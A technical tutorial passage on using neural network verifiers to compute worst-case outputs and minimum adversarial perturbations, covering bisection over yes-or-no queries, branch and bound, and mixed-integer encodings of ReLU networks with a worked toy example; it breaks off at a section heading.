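# Using formal verifiers as optimisers: the largest failure in an input region and the smallest perturbation that causes one

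## What a yes-or-no verifier answers, and the two quantities it does not

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, by computation, that the network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. Testing cannot prove this, because even a small region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and testing tries only some of them. A verifier takes a network, a region and a property, and either proves that the property holds throughout the region or returns an input that violates it. In an early success, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

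Often, though, an engineer needs to know how large the worst error in the region is, or how small a change to an input can cause a failure. A verifier doesn't normally give either number, but with some extra work it can give both.

### Networks built from ReLUs

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output z, computes Wz + b for a fixed matrix W and a fixed vector b, and applies a simple function to every coordinate of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x). The unit is called active when x is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when x is negative and is replaced with 0. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

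A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides its input space into flat-sided cells, each made up of the inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units. Because the pattern is fixed within a cell, the whole network is a single affine function there, a matrix times the input plus a constant. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that convolutions and max-pooling also preserve this structure, while smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid do not.

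A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand and will serve as the running example:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The first unit becomes active at 0 and the second at 0.5, so there are three cells. Below 0 both units are inactive and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 0.5 only the first is active, and f(x) = 2x. Above 0.5 both are active, and f(x) = 2x − 3(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − x.

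### The query

A verification query concerns a statement of the form

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y,

where X is a set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. Take an image classifier and a photograph x0 that it labels correctly. To check that small disturbances leave the label alone, let X contain every image within ε of x0, and let Y contain every output in which the correct label still scores highest. The usual measure of distance here is the l-infinity distance, the largest change made to any single coordinate (for an image, to any single pixel). It makes X a box, which a handful of linear inequalities can describe.

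Tools usually take the question in the opposite form: is there an x in X whose output lies in the failure set? VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, uses this format (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, *Iterated Narrow Networks*, 2026). According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), each verifier had its own input format before 2020; the shared format, VNN-LIB, uses the same answers as logic solvers, SAT and UNSAT. SAT means that a failing input exists, so the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds, though newcomers tend to read the two answers backwards.

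Some verifiers return more than a verdict. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) lists methods that report the largest disturbance the network tolerates, or the full set of outputs that inputs in X can produce. Verification and optimisation have therefore always overlapped somewhat, but the standard query returns a verdict, with a counterexample when there is one.

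### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false. It is complete if it also settles every query, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

Papers define "complete" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In their formal definitions, Liu and colleagues require a complete solver never to answer "unknown" and never to report a false violation, and they treat termination separately. Their introduction uses a looser definition, in which a complete algorithm recognises every property that holds. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, require only that any violation a complete algorithm reports be real. Taken literally, this definition would include a program that always answered "unknown". Katz and colleagues call a set of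 derivation rules complete if some sequence of rule applications always leads to SAT or UNSAT, which does not guarantee that a particular program will find that sequence.

The strict sense is the useful one for optimisation, because an "unknown" leaves the value in doubt and a wrong verdict makes the proved bound wrong.

### The two optimisation problems

Strong and colleagues state both of the problems that concern engineers here. The first is output optimisation:

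maximise c·f(x) subject to x ∈ X.

The vector c defines the combination of outputs to maximise. For a classifier, this combination might be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, so a positive maximum means the network misclassifies some input in the region. The objective must be linear in the outputs, but layers appended to the network can approximate nonlinear functions such as the square of an output.

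The second problem is the minimum adversarial perturbation:

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to f(x) ∈ F,

where x0 is a given input and F is the set of outputs that count as failures. The distance can be l-infinity or another norm.

The first problem is to find the worst output when the input may change by up to a fixed amount. The second is to find the closest input that produces a given failure. Strong and colleagues illustrate both with a self-driving car. For the first, they ask how far the steering wheel could wrongly turn if every pixel of the camera image may be off by up to 5%. For the second, they ask for the smallest change to an image that would make the network mistake a person for a stop sign. A rough bound may not help with these questions. They give the example of a proof that the most extreme steering angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees, which can be correct but still give an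 engineer very little information about the car.

Both answers are easy to find for the toy network. The first is the maximum of f over X = [−1, 1]. On the flat piece, f is 0. On the rising piece, f = 2x is largest at the right-hand end, x = 0.5, where it equals 1. On the falling piece, f = 1.5 − x is largest at the left-hand end, which is the same point, so the maximum over X is 1.

Now let x0 = 0 and count any output of at least 0.8 as a failure. The rising piece, 2x, reaches 0.8 at x = 0.4, and the falling piece, 1.5 − x, stays at or above 0.8 until x = 0.7. The failing inputs are therefore exactly those from 0.4 to 0.7. The nearest of them to 0 is 0.4, so the minimum adversarial perturbation is 0.4. If the failure level were 1.2, no input would fail and the second problem would have no solution, which a solver must also be able to report.

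### Why one query is not enough, and several are

If we ask a verifier whether f stays below 0.8 on [−1, 1], the answer is no, and the verifier might return x = 0.6 as a counterexample, since f(0.6) = 0.9. This is a real failure, but the worst one is at x = 0.5 and the one nearest to 0 is at x = 0.4. The verifier does not search for either, because it stops at the first counterexample it finds. A proof is no more informative. If the verifier proves that f stays below 1.2, the proof alone is consistent with a maximum of 1.19 or 0.3.

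Bunel and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of optimisation. They add a final layer to the network so that a single output is positive exactly when the property holds. The verifier then needs only the sign of that output's minimum over the region. The minimum itself would be the margin by which the property holds, but a verifier built to give yes-or-no answers saves time by not computing it.

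Several queries can recover the number because the answer switches only once as the threshold changes. An input that reaches 0.8 also reaches every lower level, so the answer to "does any input in X reach d?" is yes for every d up to the maximum and no for every d above it. For distances, a failure within 0.4 of x0 is also within 0.5 of it, so the answer switches from no to yes as the radius grows. One yes and one no therefore place the true value between two thresholds, and further queries can narrow that range.

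Katz and colleagues tested five inputs of an ACAS Xu network at five radii each. For the first input, their verifier proved that no adversarial input existed within a radius of 0.01 or 0.025, but found one at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. The minimum adversarial perturbation is therefore more than 0.025 and at most 0.05. For the fifth input, the verifier proved that no adversarial input existed even within the largest radius, 0.1, which gives a lower bound on the minimum perturbation but no upper bound.

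### How hard the problems are

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a failing input exists is NP-complete. For a problem of this kind a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of logic, into a network. In 3-SAT the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every one of n clauses holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a unit that computes

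1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

where the q's are the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Add up the clause outputs, and the sum can reach n exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that could settle every such query quickly would settle 3-SAT quickly as well.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two gaps in the published proof. The first is in the step from 0-or-1 inputs to real-valued ones. Katz and colleagues try to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The second is in the check of a proposed solution, because a real-valued input could in principle take unlimited space to write down. Sälzer and Lange avoid this by guessing, for each ReLU, whether it is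 active. The remaining problem is linear, and standard theory guarantees that if it has a solution, it has one of manageable length. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem is solvable in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit.

Otherwise, simplifying the network helps little. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves it NP-complete for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still unknown. The toy network is easy because it has two ReLUs; having only one input would not be enough to make it easy.

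The exact maximum can be found by listing every cell, maximising the affine function on each, and keeping the largest value. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the running time of this method at about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial, for a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units. They also show that, under a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 units, so the first factor is 50^30, or roughly 10^51. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard.

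By comparison, getting from yes-or-no answers to an optimum seems to take little extra computation. Once the maximum is known, comparing it with a threshold answers any threshold query, so optimising is at least as hard as deciding. Threshold queries can also be used to find the optimum, because a query at the midpoint of an interval that contains it halves the interval. Shrinking an interval of length 2 to less than 0.0001 takes 15 queries. Har-Peled (2020) gives the same argument for shortest paths in a graph, where the number of calls to the yes-or-no routine grows only with the logarithm of the range of possible lengths.

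So in theory, finding the number takes a logarithmic factor more work than getting a yes-or-no answer. But queries about the same network can differ enormously in running time. For the fifth input in their table, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove safety within 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to prove it within 0.1. A method that avoids a few slow queries, or reuses work from earlier ones, can save far more time than the logarithmic factor suggests. This is the reason to consider alternatives to plain repeated queries, such as giving the network to a general-purpose optimiser or changing a verifier's own search, as Strong and colleagues did in their tool MarabouOpt.

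### Linear programs, relaxation, and branch and bound

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. Solvers handle LPs in polynomial time. Maximising or minimising a ReLU network's output over a single cell is an LP, because the network is affine there and the cell's boundaries are flat. In the toy network, one such LP is maximising 2x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. The only difficulty is that there may be very many cells.

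A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one that keeps every true solution and lets in some false ones, so its maximum is never below the true maximum. For ReLUs, the usual relaxation replaces the bent graph of max(0, x) with the triangle that encloses it. Write a and b for the outputs of the toy network's first and second units. Over [−1, 1], the relaxation gives the linear constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first unit, and b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.5 and b ≤ (x + 1)/4 for the second. Maximising 2a − 3b is now an LP, and its maximum is 1.5, at x = 0.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0. The real first unit outputs 0.5 at that x, so the network cannot produce these values together, but 1.5 is still a proven upper bound on f over the interval. The bound depends heavily on how tight the relaxation is. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, drops the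 sloping upper edge and keeps only a flat ceiling, here a ≤ 1, which raises the bound to 2.

An incomplete verifier that stopped at the triangle could prove that f stays below 1.6, but it would have to return "unknown" for a bound of 1.2.

Branch and bound removes that doubt by splitting. The search tracks the incumbent, which is the best value that an actual input has achieved, and a proved bound on what any input could achieve. Their difference is the optimality gap. Running the toy network on x = 0.5 gives an incumbent of 1, and the relaxation gives a bound of 1.5, so the gap is 0.5. The search then splits on the first unit. If the unit is inactive, then a = 0 and 2a − 3b cannot exceed 0, which is below the incumbent, so the search drops that branch. If it is active, then a = x exactly, and the LP's maximum falls to 1, at x = 0.5 and b = 0, which the real network does achieve. The gap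 is now zero, so the search ends after one split. With n ReLUs the tree can grow to 2^n branches, though a good relaxation lets the search prune most of them early. A search can also split the input region instead of the units.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) observes that many complete verifiers already work this way. However, they stop once they have answered the yes-or-no question. If the question is whether f stays below 0.8, the input x = 0.5 shows that it does not, before any splitting. An optimiser that reaches the same input has an incumbent of 1 and must still prove that no other input gives a larger value.

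## Finding the number by repeated yes-or-no queries

An unmodified verifier can find the largest failure or the smallest perturbation to any chosen precision with a series of yes-or-no queries. Bisection is the standard way to choose the queries. Strong and colleagues call this approach well established, citing its use by Carlini and colleagues in 2017. Strong and colleagues used MarabouBin, a bisecting version of the verifier Marabou, as the baseline for their own optimiser.

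### The bisection algorithm

For output optimisation, let p* be the largest value of c·f(x) over the region X. The search keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on p*.

1. Choose the initial bounds. Running the network on any input in X gives a valid ℓ, and a relaxation gives a valid u.
2. Set d to the midpoint, (ℓ + u)/2, and ask the verifier whether any x in X has c·f(x) ≥ d.
3. If the answer is yes, raise ℓ to d. If it is no, lower u to d.
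4. Stop if u − ℓ is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For the minimum adversarial perturbation, ℓ and u are distances from the input x0. The lower bound can start at 0, but the upper bound must start at a radius that contains a failure. Katz and colleagues never found such a radius for their fifth ACAS Xu input. The query at d is whether any input within distance d of x0 fails. Here the updates are reversed, so a yes lowers u to d and a no raises ℓ to d.

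Each query halves the interval, so an initial width w shrinks to w/2ⁿ after n queries. Reaching a tolerance t therefore takes log2(w/t) queries, rounded up. For the toy network, running the input x = 0 gives ℓ = 0 and the triangle relaxation gives u = 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, w/t is 15,000, which lies between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴, so the search takes 14 queries. A perturbation search from 0 to 0.05 with the same tolerance has w/t = 500 and takes 9 queries. Making the tolerance a thousand times finer adds only about ten queries.

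The first toy query tests whether any input reaches 0.75. One does, so ℓ becomes 0.75. The next midpoint is 1.125, which no input reaches, so u becomes 1.125. The next two queries return yes at 0.9375 and no at 1.03125, which leaves an interval about 0.09 wide around the true maximum of 1.

Strong and colleagues note that without a tolerance, the search always terminates if the computer stores the bounds as floating-point numbers, but may not if they are exact real numbers. In the toy network's search, every threshold is 1.5 multiplied by a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, so no threshold can equal the maximum, which is 1. In exact arithmetic, the interval would keep shrinking around the maximum without ever closing.

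### Using the counterexample's own value

A yes answer comes with an input that often does better than the threshold requires. Suppose the verifier answers the first toy query, at 0.75, by returning x = 0.6. The network's output there is 0.9, so we can raise ℓ to 0.9 rather than only to 0.75.

The same trick works for distances. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a radius search that sets the upper bound to the counterexample's actual distance from x0. In the toy problem with x0 = 0 and a failure level of 0.8, a query at radius 0.5 might return x = 0.45. The upper bound then drops to 0.45 instead of 0.5, which is closer to the true answer of 0.4.

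Even a counterexample at the maximum may not reduce the number of queries. If the first toy counterexample happens to be x = 0.5, ℓ is already the exact maximum, 1, but u is still 1.5. Bringing u down to within 0.0001 of ℓ by halving takes another 13 queries, so the total is still 14. If the second query instead asked whether any input reaches 1.0001, a "no" would finish the search in two queries. However, a query so close to the maximum may take far longer than one at 1.25.

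### Why the queries near the answer cost most

To answer no, a verifier must bring its bound below d in every branch of the search. The toy network never needs more than one split for this. In a large network, if d is just above the maximum, even a small relaxation error can keep the bound above d, so the verifier may have to split many more times.

Yes answers also get harder to find as the threshold rises, because fewer inputs reach it. In the toy example, the output reaches 0.75 for inputs from 0.375 to 0.75, but it reaches 0.99 only for inputs from 0.495 to 0.51.

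Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, observed that solving time for networks made of Boolean gates rose as the threshold approached the point where the answer switches. Bisection makes most of its queries near that point. In the 14-query toy search, every threshold from the eighth onwards lies within 0.006 of the true maximum. A few late queries can therefore take up most of the total time, so the number of queries is a poor guide to it.

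The queries also repeat a lot of work. The toy queries at 0.9375 and 1.03125 concern the same network and input region, and a verifier that starts afresh each time recomputes the same bounds and makes many of the same splits. Strong and colleagues say they built the optimisation into the verifier because these calls overlap and take a lot of computation.

A query that times out moves neither bound. If this happens at the midpoint, Elsaleh and colleagues try a quarter of the way up from the lower bound, then a quarter of the way down from the upper bound, then the corresponding eighths. Once a query returns yes or no, the search goes back to midpoints. If the overall time budget runs out first, the search returns its current interval, which still contains the true value but may be too wide to be useful.

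### Starting from an attack

One remedy is to start with a narrower interval. An attack can supply one end of it. An attack is a program that searches for failing inputs, often by following the network's gradient. It does not prove that it has found the nearest or worst failure, but any failure it finds is real, so the distance to that failure is an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. For output optimisation, the attack's best output is a valid ℓ. An incomplete verifier can supply a bound on the other side, often quickly.

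This saves only one query each time it halves the initial interval, but it can save a lot of time if the queries it removes are slow. An attack that finds a value very close to the optimum also makes the two-query gamble described above more attractive.

### Reusing work between queries

A verifier can also reuse work from one query in the next. Research on this began with a different problem, in which the network changes and the property stays the same. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced IVAN, a verifier for slightly updated networks. IVAN modifies the search tree from the proof about the old network and starts the new search from the leaves of the modified tree instead of from a single root. It also adjusts its choice of splits according to how well each one worked the first time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound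 Trees* (2025) describes later work that extended this by estimating how far each node of the tree needs expanding.

In bisection, the network stays fixed while the threshold or radius changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) adapts IVAN's idea to a series of robustness queries about one network by storing the subproblems at the leaves of one search and starting the next search from them. This is safe whichever way the query changes, because the leaves together still cover every case and the verifier checks each one again.

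Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conclusions as well as splits. When their verifier proves that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs cannot lead to a failure, it records that combination as a conflict. In the toy network, f is 0 whenever the first unit is inactive, so no failure at level 0.75 is possible there, and "first unit inactive" is a conflict. In later queries, a SAT solver (a program for logical formulas) compares the ReLU choices made so far with the recorded conflicts. It then either discards the branch or determines which state another ReLU must be in.

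A conflict carries over only to a query whose input region and failure set both lie inside those of the earlier query. If a combination cannot cause a failure within radius 0.05, it cannot cause one within 0.03, but it might within 0.07. The radius search therefore takes conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii. By the same rule, an output search could pass conflicts from lower thresholds to higher ones.

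This restriction makes reusing conflicts much less useful for bisection. After a proof that radius 0.03 is safe, every later query is at a larger radius, so the conflicts from that proof are never used again. Later queries can reuse conflicts only from queries that found a counterexample or timed out, and a query that finds a counterexample stops before it has explored the whole tree.

The measured gain is modest, probably in part for this reason. Elsaleh and colleagues computed robustness radii to a precision of 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a small fully connected network. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35. It also raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185, but more than four in five remained unfinished either way. In another of their tests, the verifier split a difficult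 input region into smaller regions after each timeout. Each new query was stricter than its parent and could reuse all of the parent's conflicts, and the speedup was 1.92.

### Several thresholds at once

With k processors, a search can test k thresholds at the same time and cut the interval into k + 1 parts. If all queries took equally long, eight processors would solve the toy problem in 5 rounds instead of 14. The speedup is less than threefold because the number of rounds is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of k + 1.

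Parallel search has another advantage when some queries about a neural network take longer than others. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) exploit this difference by using k-binary search to find an image's critical epsilon, the largest perturbation for which the network provably keeps the correct label. They adapted the method from work by Cicalese and colleagues on searching when answers arrive late or not at all.

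Their main experiment tests 200 possible perturbation sizes: 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 0.399. With k = 2, the search starts one query about a third of the way along this list, near 0.13, and another about two thirds of the way along, near 0.27. What happens next depends on which query finishes first and with what answer:

- A proof that 0.27 is safe also covers 0.13, so the search stops the query at 0.13 and continues above 0.27.
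- A counterexample at 0.13 is also a counterexample at 0.27, so the search stops the query at 0.27 and continues below 0.13.
- A proof at 0.13 or a counterexample at 0.27 leaves the other query undecided. That query keeps running, and the free processor starts a new one in the middle of the remaining range.

The search yields the largest value in the list that the verifier proved safe and the smallest at which it found a counterexample. If 0.003 is safe and 0.005 is not, Bosman and colleagues record 0.003 as the critical epsilon. They call the distance between the two values the verification gap. The gap is at least one step of the list, here 0.002, and it widens if queries at the values in between time out or run out of memory.

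They compared five values of k on training images from MNIST, giving each query one processor core and one hour.

| Queries at once (k) | Average queries per image | Share of queries cancelled | Elapsed time per image | Processor time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 1% | 9,781 s | 10,162 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 15% | 6,717 s | 12,750 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 31% | 5,574 s | 19,582 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 49% | 4,433 s | 27,234 s |
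| 16 | 22.5 | 48% | 5,878 s | 15,657 s |

Eight parallel queries cut the elapsed time by a factor of 2.2 and used 2.7 times as much processor time. All five settings found the same critical epsilons.

Ordinary bisection over 200 candidates should need at most 8 queries (log2 of 200, rounded up). The search averaged 12.7 because failed queries forced it to try other values. Out-of-memory errors affected 39% of the queries at k = 1 and 1% at k = 2, so some of the apparent benefit of a second query may come from having fewer failures.

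### The distribution of critical epsilons

Studies of robustness usually fix one perturbation size and report the share of images that are safe at that size. Bosman and colleagues instead computed the critical epsilon of each image, for 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are common in verification research. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and excluded the images each network misclassified, which left 2,301 combinations of network and image. They found a critical epsilon for every combination, and a failed query widened the gap in only 61 of them.

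The results show that testing at only one perturbation size can be misleading. At 0.012, a common choice, one network was safe on all of its training images and another on 93%. At 0.04 the order was reversed, with the first network safe on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical epsilons were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues tested this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the observed and proposed distributions. They also found no significant difference between training and test images. They suggest that a modest sample of images could therefore be used to estimate how robust a network is on unverified inputs, which would save many queries.

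I would treat the log-normal curve as a good approximation and no more.

With about 100 images per network, the test can easily miss a moderate departure from the curve. When Bosman and colleagues repeated it with 400 other images on five of the networks, the larger samples no longer passed. They attributed this to the test being too strict for large samples whose values come from a fixed list. The pattern also mostly disappeared in MNIST networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked images as well as ordinary ones.

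### The cost on larger networks

Bosman and colleagues then moved to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They switched to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. They went back to running one query at a time because they could not reliably stop a query partway through on that hardware. The perturbation sizes now rose in steps of 1/255, one brightness level of a pixel.

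On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, every query failed for 30% of the test images after ordinary training and for 51% to 62% after adversarial training. On the two fully connected GTSRB networks, at least one query succeeded for every image, but failed queries widened the gap between the largest radius proved safe and the nearest known failure for 25% to 85% of the images, depending on the network and its training. In the worst case, the critical epsilon, which is the largest radius proved safe, averaged 0.015 and the gap averaged 0.029. The nearest known failure was therefore about three times as far away as that radius, and the true minimum could lie anywhere between the two.

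That network took about 7 hours of graphics-processor time per image and 1,180 hours in total. Nearly all of that time went to 1,169 queries that timed out after the full hour without an answer. Bosman and colleagues attribute failures like these to the difficulty of queries close to the switch from safe to unsafe. Hardware also contributed, since their graphics cards had 11 GB of memory each and many queries ended in errors instead of timeouts.

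They knew of optimisers that compute the minimum perturbation directly, including MarabouOpt, but chose bisection because it works with any verifier. An integrated optimiser supports only the layers and properties that its underlying verifier can handle. In their study, bisection let them switch verifiers when the networks became too large for the first one, without changing the search.

### Confidence thresholds, image changes and pixel counts

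Bisection works on any quantity along which the verifier's answer switches once, not just output values and distances. Kresse and colleagues used it to find a confidence threshold for networks built from two-input logic gates. A network's confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that are on. The property requires that if the network classifies an input with confidence above κ, it must give every similar input the same label. Raising κ makes this easier to satisfy, so they could bisect to find the smallest κ for which the property holds, to within 0.05.

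A threshold κ found this way can be uninformative, because the property holds trivially if no input produces a confidence above κ. Kresse and colleagues therefore checked whether some input reaches the threshold they found. For one income-prediction dataset, no input did at the loosest definitions of "similar".

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied a prototype Airbus network that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people on a runway. They tested nine levels of contrast change on each of 1,145 images. With nine levels, the answer can switch in ten possible places, so bisection needs at most four queries per image if none times out. They called the verifier 3,915 times, about 3.4 times per image, and deduced the other 62% of the answers.

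Noise and brightness changes can occur together, so Elboher and colleagues searched a grid of combinations instead of a line. The search follows the border between safe and unsafe combinations. Suppose it starts at the lowest noise level and the largest brightness change. If that combination is safe, so is every smaller brightness change at the same noise level, and the search moves to the next noise level. If it is unsafe, so is every higher noise level with the same brightness change, and the search moves to a smaller brightness change. This let them deduce 59% of the results without calling the verifier.

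When a perturbation is measured by the number of pixels it changes, the candidates are whole numbers and the search needs no tolerance. If the verifier proves that no change to four pixels causes a failure, and some change to five does, the minimum is exactly five. But each query is harder because the verifier must cover every possible choice of pixels, and an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five.

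Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, tested fixed budgets of three to six pixels instead of bisecting. For most of their networks, they first ran an attack and recorded the smallest number of pixels with which it succeeded on each image. They skipped queries at or above that number because the attack had already answered them. Among the remaining cases, their verifier proved 99.8% safe at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. If the attack succeeds on an image with six pixels and the verifier proves the image safe at five, the minimum is exactly six. If the proof at five fails, the minimum is known only to lie within an interval.

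## Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

Bisection runs a verifier on one threshold at a time, whereas a mixed-integer program (MIP) lets a solver find the largest failure or the smallest perturbation in a single run. The engineer writes the network as linear constraints, gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, and states which quantity to maximise or minimise. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi then finds the optimum by branch and bound. Operations researchers have handled piecewise-linear functions this way for decades, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues recount in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2025).

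### One ReLU in four inequalities

Take a single ReLU with input x and output y = max(0, x), and suppose that x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the unit with a 0/1 variable a and four constraints:

y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0.

The variable a is a switch, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

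- If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, and together with y ≥ 0 it forces y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0. The first becomes y ≤ x − l, which always holds because x is at least l.
- If a = 1, the first constraint becomes y ≤ x, and together with y ≥ x it forces y = x. The fourth then requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which always holds.

Each x therefore allows only the correct y. (At x = 0 the switch can take either value, but y is 0 in both cases.) If the range of x lies entirely on one side of 0, the unit is stable and needs no switch, because y is either always 0 or always equal to x.

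To get a bound, the solver relaxes the problem by letting a take any value from 0 to 1. The third constraint then requires a to be at least y/u, and the first requires it to be at most (x − l − y)/(−l). A suitable a exists only if the first of these numbers is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses exactly the triangle used earlier to relax the toy network.

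Max-pooling works similarly. Each candidate gets its own switch, exactly one switch must be on, and the output equals the candidate whose switch is on.

### Three problems from the same constraints

Once every unit has its constraints, each solution of the program gives the input, the output and every intermediate value of a real run of the network. The same program can serve three purposes.

For a yes-or-no query, the engineer constrains the output to lie in the failure set and gives the solver no objective. Any solution is a counterexample, and proving that no solution exists proves the property. For output optimisation, the engineer removes the failure constraint and has the solver maximise c·f(x). To find the minimum adversarial perturbation, the engineer keeps the failure constraint and has the solver minimise the distance from x0.

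The distance being minimised has to be rewritten in linear form, because absolute values and maxima are not linear. For the l-infinity distance, Tjeng and colleagues add one variable ε and require ε ≥ xj − x0j and ε ≥ x0j − xj for every input coordinate j. Minimising ε makes it equal the largest change to any coordinate. For the l1 distance, which is the sum of all the changes, each coordinate gets its own variable with the same two constraints, and the solver minimises their total. Neither distance needs extra binary variables. The Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must accept quadratic objectives.

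### The toy network as a program

Call the outputs of the toy network's two units y1 and y2 and their switches a1 and a2. The first unit's input is x, which ranges from −1 to 1. The second unit's input is x − 0.5, which ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. To find the largest output, the solver maximises 2·y1 − 3·y2 subject to:

- y1 ≤ x + (1 − a1), y1 ≥ x, y1 ≤ a1, y1 ≥ 0
- y2 ≤ (x − 0.5) + 1.5(1 − a2), y2 ≥ x − 0.5, y2 ≤ 0.5·a2, y2 ≥ 0
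- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with a1 and a2 each 0 or 1

Relaxing both switches at the root of the search tree gives the triangle LP solved earlier, whose maximum is 1.5. That solution requires a1 = 0.75, but a switch must be on or off, so the solver splits the problem on a1. As before, the maximum is 1 in the active branch and 0 in the inactive branch, so the overall maximum is 1.

For the minimum perturbation from x0 = 0 with a failure level of 0.8, the solver minimises ε subject to ε ≥ x, ε ≥ −x and 2·y1 − 3·y2 ≥ 0.8. The relaxation at the root gives a lower bound of only 0 on ε. At x = 0 the triangle allows y1 to be as large as 0.5, which gives a relaxed output of 1, so x0 itself appears to fail. The solver then splits on a1. If the first unit is inactive, the output cannot be positive and the branch has no solution. If it is active, 2x must be at least 0.8, so the minimum ε is 0.4, achieved at x =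 0.4.

### Incumbent, bound and gap

While it runs, a MIP solver displays the incumbent's value, the best proved bound and the gap between them, often as a percentage of the incumbent's value. In the toy maximisation, the gap of 0.5 at the root would appear as 50%. In a minimisation, the incumbent lies above the true optimum and the bound lies below it.

Both numbers remain valid if the solver runs out of time, which is a real advantage over a bisection query that times out.

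Solvers also stop when the gap falls below a chosen tolerance. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, used a 1% tolerance in experiments on choosing an advertising budget, where a plan 1% short of the best does little harm. With that tolerance, a solver could stop on the toy maximisation with an incumbent of 1 and a bound of 1.01. An engineer who needs a guarantee should quote the bound, because the incumbent is only the worst failure found so far.

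The size of the remaining gap depends partly on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues measured the share of MNIST test images that a network can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by at most 0.1. Gurobi resolved every image and gave exactly 4.38%, at an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Cbc, an open-source solver, averaged 18.9 seconds and left the answer between 4.30% and 4.82%. GLPK, also open-source, averaged 35.8 seconds and left it between 3.50% and 7.30%.

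### Finding l and u

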